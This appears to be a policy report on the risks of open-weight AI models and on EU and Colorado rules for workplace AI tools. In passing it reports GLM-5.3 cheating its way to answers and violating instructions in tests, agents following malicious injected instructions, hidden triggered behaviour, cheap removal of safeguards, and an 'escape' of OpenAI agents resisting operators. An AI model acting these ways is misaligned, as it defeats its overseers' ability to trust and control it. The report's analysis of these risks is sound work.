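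When GLM-5.2 came out, anyone could already pay for similar abilities by using GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6. Its release added risk mostly because no host could refuse requests or ban users.

GLM-5.3 is a harder case because the comparable closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, was not generally available. Anthropic had limited it to trusted defenders so that they could fix software before attackers had anything similar. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack from a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's release gave the public an ability that had been scarce, so its marginal risk is much larger than GLM-5.2's.

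Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same release also helps defenders, who can run GLM-5.3 on confidential code without sending it to another company. Whether this benefit outweighs the harm depends partly on how quickly defenders can find and fix many flaws, since an attacker needs only one that is still unpatched.

Real incidents have so far provided weaker evidence than tests. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued in October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a fair reply to predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, so a lack of attributed attacks does not show that none took place.

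Judging every release by its marginal risk can also hide a rise in total risk. If each of ten releases raises expected harm by 5 percent over the one before, the ten together raise it by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Each developer can justify its release by pointing to the others. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) would judge Chinese systems by their absolute capabilities and not just by how far they trail American ones.

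The absolute approach is better for deciding how well banks and hospitals need to defend themselves, since they face the total risk. Marginal risk is more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish, because withholding a model does not undo earlier releases. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk but advise developers to periodically review whether the cumulative trend warrants a stricter threshold.

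### A framework for deciding whether to release

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 tries to turn these considerations into a decision. It covers only open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in risky fields, and leaves the many smaller open models alone. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things together:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model. A closed model runs under conditions that its host chooses, while an open one may end up in a hospital, a bank or a private project with no oversight.
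- Threat sources are the people or faults that could cause harm. They range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources like the developer's own.
- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For an open model, this means what a well-resourced actor could get out of it after further training, rather than how it behaves on release day.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example through better computer security. Open release can itself improve resilience by giving defenders the model.

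A model crosses the threshold when its environment, the threats and its capability together exceed what society can absorb. The framework does not assign scores, so two developers could disagree about the same model. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the society that receives it, but a release reaches every country at once. A model that well-defended American banks could withstand might overwhelm a small country's hospitals.

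The framework sets lower capability triggers for open models than for closed ones. A developer that sells access to a model can block suspicious requests and close accounts, so it might reasonably offer one that gives some help with cyberattacks. If it planned to publish the weights, it would have to treat the same ability as more dangerous.

The assessment has three possible results. The developer can publish the weights in full if the risk would stay acceptable after the safeguards were removed. It can choose a staged or restricted release, perhaps beginning with vetted researchers. It should suspend the release if the model crosses a red line, which is an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable. The depth of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only light checks.

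Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a careful release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. This gave security partners time to examine the model, which is more than many developers offer. But within weeks of publication, testers were getting past the safeguards cheaply and often. By the framework's standard, Z.AI should have assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards and asked whether what the model could do without them was acceptable. The framework is voluntary and leaves that decision to a company with a commercial interest in releasing.

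Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness makes worse because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights increases this risk compared with a closed release. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is consistent with judging marginal risk. A model could also resist its operators on a closed developer's servers, as the August escape of OpenAI's agents showed.

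The omission is still debatable. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can shut down every copy, whereas the developer of a closed model can shut down every authorised one. That would make an uncontrolled open model harder to stop, even if openness did not make it more likely to misbehave. The framework includes loss of control among the red lines that would suspend a release, so a developer would have to test for it, but would have no guidance on how publishing the weights changes the risk.

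### What a self-hosting firm risks

For a firm such as the manufacturer, the main benefit of self-hosting is that it can keep its data in-house. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that even congressional critics of Chinese models see much less danger of user data going directly to China when a company runs the models on American servers. But the firm takes over work that a host would otherwise do. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring, security testing and enforcement of the firm's policies.

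#### Hidden behaviour and insecure output

A model can behave well in tests and badly in rare, untested situations. Its trainer might have deliberately taught it to behave badly in response to a particular phrase, or the behavior might be an accident of training. The firm has the weights but cannot read them like ordinary program code, so inspecting them does not rule out such behavior.

Researchers have found one such pattern in some Chinese models, which wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the congressional report. This could be a side effect of training the models to avoid those subjects, and the finding does not show that anyone intended it. Either way, the manufacturer should review and test generated code before using it, whichever country the model comes from.

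Models may also fail to follow instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 violated its instructions. Other models may follow instructions from strangers. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the CNAS report's finding that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI had published the same ratio in 2025 for an older DeepSeek model, so it is weak evidence about current ones. This weakness makes prompt injection easier, so it matters most if the firm gives the model tools.

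The firm can also make a safe model less safe by accident. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training. If the manufacturer trains K3.1 Pro on its repair manuals, it should repeat the safety tests afterwards instead of relying on Moonshot's results.

#### Licences and updates

IANS notes that a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer later changes the terms for newer versions. The manufacturer would face difficulty when it wanted to upgrade. Moonshot's K3 licence already requires companies to negotiate before they sell the model as a service. A future licence could extend that requirement to internal use, or Moonshot could stop publishing weights.

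The firm could then keep using an ageing model or switch to another supplier. Switching is often easy because many models accept the same kind of request. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one it had built into a larger system might take six months.

A firm that stays on the old version has to find and install any security fixes itself and check that its own changes still work. When many products use the same base model, one uncorrected flaw can affect all of them. If a derivative has a new name, its users may not realise that a warning about the original applies to them.

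### The House committees' report

*Beijing's AI Playbook* makes the most extensive official case against relying on Chinese open models. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released it on 20 November 2026. When their inquiry opened in April, the Select Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), accused Airbnb and Anysphere of threatening critical infrastructure by building products on Chinese models.

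The committees later added DoorDash as a third case study. The House Homeland Security Committee says the committees reviewed the companies' documents, written answers and internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, and consulted AI developers, security executives, officials and academics. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the inquiry also examined US policy on open-weight AI.

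The three companies explained their own reasons and costs, so the method gives good evidence of why companies choose these models. It cannot establish how common the practice is, and the report calls the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Some of the consulted developers may also compete with the Chinese models, and the public cannot check the evidence in a classified annex.

The report makes five findings. The table separates the published evidence for each from what the evidence leaves open.

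| Finding | Evidence | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses use Chinese open models widely, but much of the use is hard to track | Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models | How many downloads led to actual use, and how many of those users were American |
| Low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the US lacks a competitive alternative | The best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones | Whether American firms would switch if a domestic model ranked higher but cost more |
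| Much of China's apparent progress comes from copying American models | In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation | How much of the models' ability came from distillation |
| Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent | Government directives, state funding, low prices and stricter new licences | Whether users of downloaded models are in fact unable to leave |
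| The risks are growing as the models improve | GLM-5.3's hacking ability, cheap safeguard removal and insecure code | Whether anyone designed the insecure output, or could exploit it |

The fifth finding merges harm to the world with harm to the user. GLM-5.3's hacking ability threatens a company whether or not the company uses the model, so choosing an American model would not protect it. The chairmen also cite breaches at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a DeepSeek model. Those breaches are likewise a reason to improve defences rather than to avoid DeepSeek at work.

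There is stronger evidence that China intends to create dependence on its models than that it has succeeded. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and they also describe state investment in developers that lose money. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to have American carriers remove. But a company can replace a model without sending an engineer to every site, and DoorDash's answers suggest that most replacements would be quick. The comparison works better for models hidden inside other products, since buyers who don't know about a model won't know to replace it.

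The report also cites Chinese military tenders that request DeepSeek and other models, some from the same families that American companies use. The tenders show that the army finds the models useful, but they are little evidence of whether the models are safe for anyone else, since any army can download open weights without the developer's help.

#### The recommendations

The 12 recommendations fall under five headings. The chairmen want the government to support American open models, identify which models companies are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying and agree long-term rules with allies. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that they asked the government to provide federal computing power to American developers of open models and to use the resulting models in its agencies.

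They would also bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese models in government work, except under limited waivers, and exclude the models from high-risk tasks in critical infrastructure. An "AI bill of materials" would list the models inside a product so buyers could trace their origins. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues" if a product costs less at first.

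The bill of materials probably has the strongest support in the report's own evidence. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on one of Moonshot's models, and the public learned this only when an outside developer recognised it. A list of components would help buyers find such models and identify which products to fix when researchers discover a flaw. The exclusion from government work relies more on suspicion. That may be enough when a government is choosing its own software, as with the DHS order against DeepSeek.

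### Whether governments should restrict open weights

American policy began with the view that restrictions should wait for evidence. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, recommended against restricting the release of weights for the models then available. It found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models, and it proposed that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. GLM-5.3 is the sort of development that such monitoring is meant to detect, so the 2024 advice is a poor argument against restrictions today.

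#### The debate over Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the question of whether Washington should ban Chinese open models. K3 had beaten Anthropic's most advanced model on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes heated arguments in Silicon Valley over such a ban.

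Weeks later, GLM-5.3 also raised security concerns. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Both companies would gain commercially if free competitors disappeared, which is a good reason to want tests by governments, though not to dismiss the warning.

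Opponents of a ban emphasise what users would lose. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* notes that open models are cheaper and give users more control. Tse and colleagues add that researchers can examine them more thoroughly, smaller companies can build on them, and communities can adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the congressional inquiry politically driven and predict higher costs for American companies and consumers.

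Most of these benefits come from openness in general, so an American open model of similar quality and price could provide them too. That is why the House chairmen combine restrictions with support for domestic developers. If a ban came before such a model existed, many companies would have to choose between a weaker open model and a more expensive closed one.

A ban would also have trouble stopping the people it targets. The US government can forbid American companies to run a Chinese model, but it cannot make a Chinese developer keep its weights secret or recall copies from other countries. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 even though the Commerce Department had already put the company on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations.

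#### Free speech

Any American ban on publishing or downloading weights would probably be challenged under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code as a form of expression. Whether weights have the same protection is unsettled. They are numbers that people cannot read the way they read code, but researchers study them and publish them to communicate results.

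The Supreme Court's 2025 TikTok decision would give the government only limited help in defending a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. The Court upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, relying on the danger that China would collect data about Americans. A model running on an American company's own servers need not send any data to China. The government would have to defend the ban on another ground, such as the risk that the models would help with cyberattacks, and show that the ban would reduce that risk.

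#### Measures short of a ban

By October, the government had chosen narrower measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of technical defences against distillation, procurement bans and support for American competitors.

In November, officials were also considering whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the plan as a way to discourage use of these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure would help customers only if it included where the model runs. A notice that a company "uses Chinese AI" would not distinguish a firm that sends prompts to China from one that keeps them on its own servers.

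#### Beijing's hesitation

The Chinese government has the most direct power over these releases, since it can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026) infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing did not consider the risks of models such as Kimi K3 unacceptable. Open releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and customers. They also suit developers that have too few chips to serve every user themselves.

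In a speech at the World AI Conference in July, President Xi Jinping both encouraged open source and called for security and controllability. Webster reads this as an unresolved tension rather than a decision in favour of openness. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict weights, because the state already monitors online communication closely and the largest models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a likelier reason.

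If he is right, China has some of the same reasons as the United States to worry about GLM-5.3, since Chinese companies also run software with flaws that foreign criminals could exploit. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that officials may treat models differently according to their risk. But the export controls that China proposed in October exempted technology already public through open-source releases.

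### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act places lighter duties on providers of open models but withdraws most of this relief when a model becomes powerful enough. Normally, providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build products on their models. Providers of qualifying open models are exempt from both duties, partly because users can examine the models themselves. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.

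To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and its provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. GLM-5.3's MIT licence, which has very few conditions, should pass this test. Kimi K3's may not, because companies need an agreement with Moonshot before they can sell the model as a service.

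Charging for the model can also end the exemption. For example, a provider that publishes the weights for free but requires users to buy support may lose it. Offering the files on a public site such as Hugging Face does not count as charging.

Open-weight models lose their exemption from the documentation duties if they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities. Kimi K2 used about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the earlier estimate, which would put it below the threshold. A model with the same design would cross it after training on about 52 trillion tokens, a little over three times as many as K2. Its provider would then have the same duties as the developer of a closed model, including evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity.

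Those duties only partly fit open models. Pre-release evaluations are at least as useful for an open model as for a closed one, because the developer has only one chance to act on the results. Protecting the weights from theft has little purpose once anyone can download them. A developer can report only the incidents that somebody tells it about.

The Act is also hard to apply to people who alter a model after its release. A company that makes significant changes can become a provider with its own duties, and the Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the changes used more than a third of the original training compute. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards for $4,400 would use far less than that, but it could affect public safety more than a much larger project to improve the model's Dutch.

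A separate exemption covers complete AI systems that developers release under open-source licences, but not high-risk or prohibited uses, or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. If the manufacturer uses an open model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool must meet the high-risk rules once they take effect, whatever the model's licence.

The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Withdrawing a closed model could end access across the EU within hours. The provider of an open model could delete its own files and ask public sites to delete theirs, but the manufacturer's copy would keep running until the manufacturer switched it off.

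## Workplace tools: risks that depend on the decision they serve

The manufacturer could use its self-hosted model to translate the canteen menu and to rank job applicants, with the same weights, servers and licence. Depending on the task, a mistake might spoil someone's lunch or keep an applicant from getting a job.

"Low-risk tool" is therefore shorthand for a low-risk use. Translation software is considered low-risk because people mostly use it for text that matters little or that they can check. If the manufacturer used it to translate the safety instructions for a metal press, one wrong word could injure an operator who had no other version to read.

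### From spelling to dismissal

The table lists common workplace uses in rough order of consequence, with their usual status under the EU's AI Act and a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Use | A typical mistake | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and translation | A wrong word | Usually no extra duties | Exempt, if the translation tool does nothing more |
| Meeting summaries | A remark credited to the wrong person | Usually no extra duties | Exempt, if the tool only summarises for a human reader |
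| Drafting | An invented fact in a report that the firm signs | The tool's provider must mark AI-generated text, except for standard editing help | Exempt, if the tool only drafts |
| Customer replies | A false promise of a refund | Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI | Usually outside the law, unless the reply settles something like a loan |
| Task allocation and monitoring | A worker loses shifts because of a faulty rating | High-risk if the system allocates work by behaviour or personal traits, or evaluates performance | Covered if the output materially influences pay or employment |
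| Hiring and dismissal | A suitable applicant never reaches a recruiter | High-risk, with narrow exceptions | Covered if the output materially influences the decision |

Someone using a spelling tool can see and fix its mistakes, but an applicant rejected because of a software mistake may never learn that software was involved. Software that also sends the rejection letters has the risks of an autonomous agent as well. Any ranking of workplace tools by risk has exceptions, since a bank's reply about a frozen account could matter more than next week's shift plan.

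### What EU law treats as high-risk at work

Annex III of the AI Act has two entries on employment. The first covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The second covers systems intended for any of these purposes:

- making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal
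- allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour

The wording on tasks covers only work allocated by behaviour or traits. It includes a program that gives the early shift to the fastest packers, but not one that gives it to the next name on a rota. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns international businesses that the European Commission treats shift-scheduling algorithms and background-check scores as presumptively high-risk, even though both may seem routine to them.

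A tool's risk class does not change because a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), "the only relevant determinant" is whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. A recruiter who reads every application is still using a high-risk system if its provider designed it to filter them. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot claim an exemption because of that oversight.

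#### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a single format.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished appraisal.
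3. It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. A check on whether one manager has started rating staff more harshly would be an example.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of these exceptions. Profiling has its GDPR meaning of automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and the definition's first example is performance at work. The exceptions therefore exclude many of the tools that managers would find most useful. A report on an employee's strengths, for example, evaluates the employee's work, so it would not qualify even if the provider called it "preparatory".

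The European Commission would treat several linked AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. A provider that splits a product for ranking job applicants into a CV formatter, a scorer and a sorter therefore could not claim an exception for each part.

The provider first judges whether an exception applies, and must document that judgement. The guidelines are not binding, although Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow them. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Once the postponed high-risk duties apply in December 2027, employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and assign trained people to oversee it.

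#### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Violators risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. A call centre may not, for example, use software to detect anger in its employees' voices. The ban does not cover software that looks for anger in the wording of their emails, but such software would probably be high-risk if the employer used it to evaluate them.

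The Act's transparency duties apply to less serious uses. Since August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, but internal memos are not covered. The company is also exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

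### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems that made important decisions about people, or were a substantial factor in making them. The law would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments.

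That law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which the legislature had passed by large majorities in both chambers. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law leaves out the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Alston & Bird notes that it also removes the exemption for small businesses, which makes it wider in that respect.

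Employers now have to prepare for the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. These are decisions that affect a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in any of seven fields, including employment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) raises the possibility that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI will delay the start date.

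The law covers a tool only if its output "materially influences" such a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law exempts spell-checkers by name, as well as tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review.

An employer must tell people before it uses a covered tool. If the decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and how the tool contributed. That person can then ask the employer to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision, though the employer must offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, violators generally get 60 days to fix a problem before enforcement, unless they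 broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

#### How much influence is material

The attorney general's office has to define "materially influence" in terms employers can apply. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards in August. Under the first, an output would fall outside the law only if its effect was trivial, and the greater weight of other factors would not be enough to make it trivial. Under the second, an output could fall outside the law if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

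The difference could decide real cases. Suppose an employer gives interviews a weight of 90 percent and an AI score a weight of 10 percent, and hires everyone who reaches 78 points. An applicant scores 80 in the interviews and 40 from the software:

(0.9 × 80) + (0.1 × 40) = 76

The applicant is rejected. With a software score of 80, the total would have been 80 and the applicant would have got the job. The software score therefore determined the outcome, but under the second standard the employer could argue that it was too minor to count because the interviews carried nine times the weight.

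According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission by the US Chamber of Commerce, the October draft adopted the second standard. But the draft keeps a presumption that an output about a person was a material influence if the decision-maker saw it and made a decision consistent with it. The employer then has to show that it was not. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software.

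The objection is logically sound, but somebody has to carry the burden of proof, and only the employer has records of how it made the decision. Experimental evidence also supports the presumption. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or unbiased AI. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90 percent of the time, so a reviewer who sincerely claims to have decided independently may be wrong.

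*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making. A tool that ranks candidates falls outside those rules if the recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to depart from it. The same tool could still be covered in Colorado, and in the EU it would be high-risk whatever the recruiter did.

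### When a meeting summariser becomes an appraisal tool

EU classification starts with the provider's intended purpose, while Colorado's depends on the role a tool's output plays in a decision. Under both, the hardest tools to classify are those whose use changes gradually after purchase. Suppose the manufacturer buys the Munich company's note-taking tool for its German offices and a small sales office in Denver.

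1. The tool transcribes team meetings and lists decisions and deadlines. Annex III does not list this use, so the provider needs no exception. Colorado exempts the tool because it only summarises.
2. In December a manager rereads the year's summaries before writing staff appraisals. The software does nothing new, and the manager could have used handwritten minutes in the same way. Its class probably stays the same. But the firm recorded the meetings to keep minutes and is now reusing the recordings to judge people, so it needs to check whether data protection law allows that.
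3. The manager asks the tool to list everything one employee contributed during the year. The firm might call this preparatory work. But the software has to select which remarks count as contributions, which comes close to evaluating the employee's performance.
4. The manager asks for the employee's strengths and weaknesses and a rating from 1 to 5. This is plainly an evaluation of performance and also profiling, so no exception applies.
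5. The firm switches on a feature that detects boredom in employees' voices. EU law bans this, whatever the manager does with the result.

In the EU, the legal class most likely changes at step 3, and certainly by step 4. In Colorado, step 3 may still fall within the exemption for summaries, but the rating in step 4 falls outside it. The law would then apply if the rating materially influenced a pay rise or a dismissal. An appraisal that affected nothing would probably not be a consequential decision.

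Only the manager's request changed between steps 1 and 4; the software and the contract stayed the same. The Munich company had to classify the tool before selling it, and may be unable to find out about the appraisals. If the Munich company markets the tool for note-taking and consistently rules out using it to evaluate staff, the manufacturer becomes the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act, just as it could by telling its purchasing agent to rank applicants. Once the high-risk duties apply, the manufacturer would need technical documentation, a risk-management system and a conformity assessment, even though it thought of the tool as note-taking software.

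Colorado reaches a similar result through liability for discrimination. *Senate Bill 26-189* protects the developer, but not the customer, when the customer uses a tool in a way the developer did not intend.

A firm's IT department is unlikely to notice when managers start using a note-taker's summaries in appraisals, because the software is still the note-taker it approved. The personnel department runs the appraisals, so it can ask managers whether AI output contributed to a rating. In Germany, employers need the consent of the works council, the employees' elected body, before they introduce technology capable of monitoring performance, so the council could insist from the start that nobody use the summaries for appraisals.

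### What ordinary tools have done

#### Leaks and wrong answers

The most common risk at work is probably that employees paste confidential material into a service their employer has not approved. In 2023, Samsung engineers put source code into ChatGPT, and another employee submitted a recording of a meeting to get minutes. Samsung then banned such tools on its devices. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to breaking company policy with it, for instance by uploading sensitive information to free public tools. People may under-report misconduct, so the true share could be higher.

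It is harder to measure how often this leads to damage. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which studied 600 organisations that had suffered breaches, found that one in five had a breach involving unapproved AI. Breaches cost about $670,000 more on average at organisations with heavy unapproved use. IBM sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. Companies that fail to control AI may also be careless in other ways, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference.

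Errors in text cause trouble when someone outside the company relies on them. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. In 2025 a support bot at Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, falsely told customers they were allowed to use the product on only one device, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

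Summaries can cause less obvious harm. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took real case notes on 617 older people in England and created versions that differed only in the person's gender. Across 29,616 pairs of summaries of these notes, Google's Gemma model described men's health needs in more serious language than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker relying on the Gemma summaries might give a woman less care. This is a problem for Colorado's exemption, because a summary can influence a decision without containing a score or a recommendation.

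#### Bias in hiring

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that measure how closely a CV matches a job description. The tests used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions across nine occupations, and only the names on the CVs changed. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1 percent of tests and names associated with women in 11.1 percent. In some comparisons, names associated with Black men lost every time.

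These were general-purpose models from 2024 rather than finished hiring products, which may include corrections for bias. Employers also consider more than a match score that can change with an applicant's name. The study shows that a company cannot assume a model is neutral just because nobody told it to consider race, but it does not measure how many people missed out on jobs.

AI can also improve hiring. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an AI interviewer or a human one. Human recruiters made every decision. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, and 17 percent more of the new staff stayed for at least a month. The experiment tested structured interviews rather than automated rejection, so it does not contradict the findings on CVs.

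*Mobley v. Workday* is a leading American lawsuit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 the federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which would make a software supplier directly liable under discrimination law. In May 2025 it let the age-discrimination claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The May 2025 ruling decided who could be invited to join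 the action, but not whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

### Whether many small harms add up

Critics of use-based rules argue that classifying uses one at a time misses their combined effect. A biased screening tool does limited damage if an applicant can apply elsewhere, but many employers buy the same tool. Suppose each tool has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. If ten employers used ten independent tools, the chance of ten wrongful rejections would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If all ten used one tool that always judged the applicant the same way, the chance would be one in five. An inspector who checked one employer would find the same error rate in both cases.

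Opponents of new rules reply that existing law already covers these harms. The GDPR applies when an employee pastes customer data into a chatbot, and the Air Canada passenger won under ordinary law on misleading statements. Discrimination law applies to employers whether they use software or not. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government case, brought under a 1967 law, alleging that its software automatically rejected older applicants. Opponents also argue that AI rules for spelling and note-taking tools would mostly create paperwork.

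The reply is convincing for harms that the victim can see. The passenger had a screenshot of what the chatbot told him, but a job applicant usually has only a rejection email and cannot sue over a ranking that nobody disclosed. American applicants also get less help from the government than before, because a 2025 presidential order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral-looking practices with unequal effects, which are the cases most likely to involve hiring software.

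Colorado's duty to explain an adverse decision would give applicants some of the information they need to use the older laws. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) describes an applicant whom an employer rejected because software inferred their socioeconomic status from their address and work history. The employer would have to disclose that inference and the data used to make it. But a notice to one applicant would not reveal that nine other employers had used the same tool. A regulator would need to test the tool or collect results from many employers to discover that, and the Colorado law requires neither.

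## Classifying a product that belongs to several categories

A firm that buys an AI product often faces several of the five categories at once. It can work out which risks it has taken on, and what to do about each, in five steps:

1. Describe the product as the firm will run it, including the model version, host, tools and intended use, and answer the five questions for that configuration.
2. List the harm that each answer makes possible.
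3. For each harm, name the party that can prevent it.
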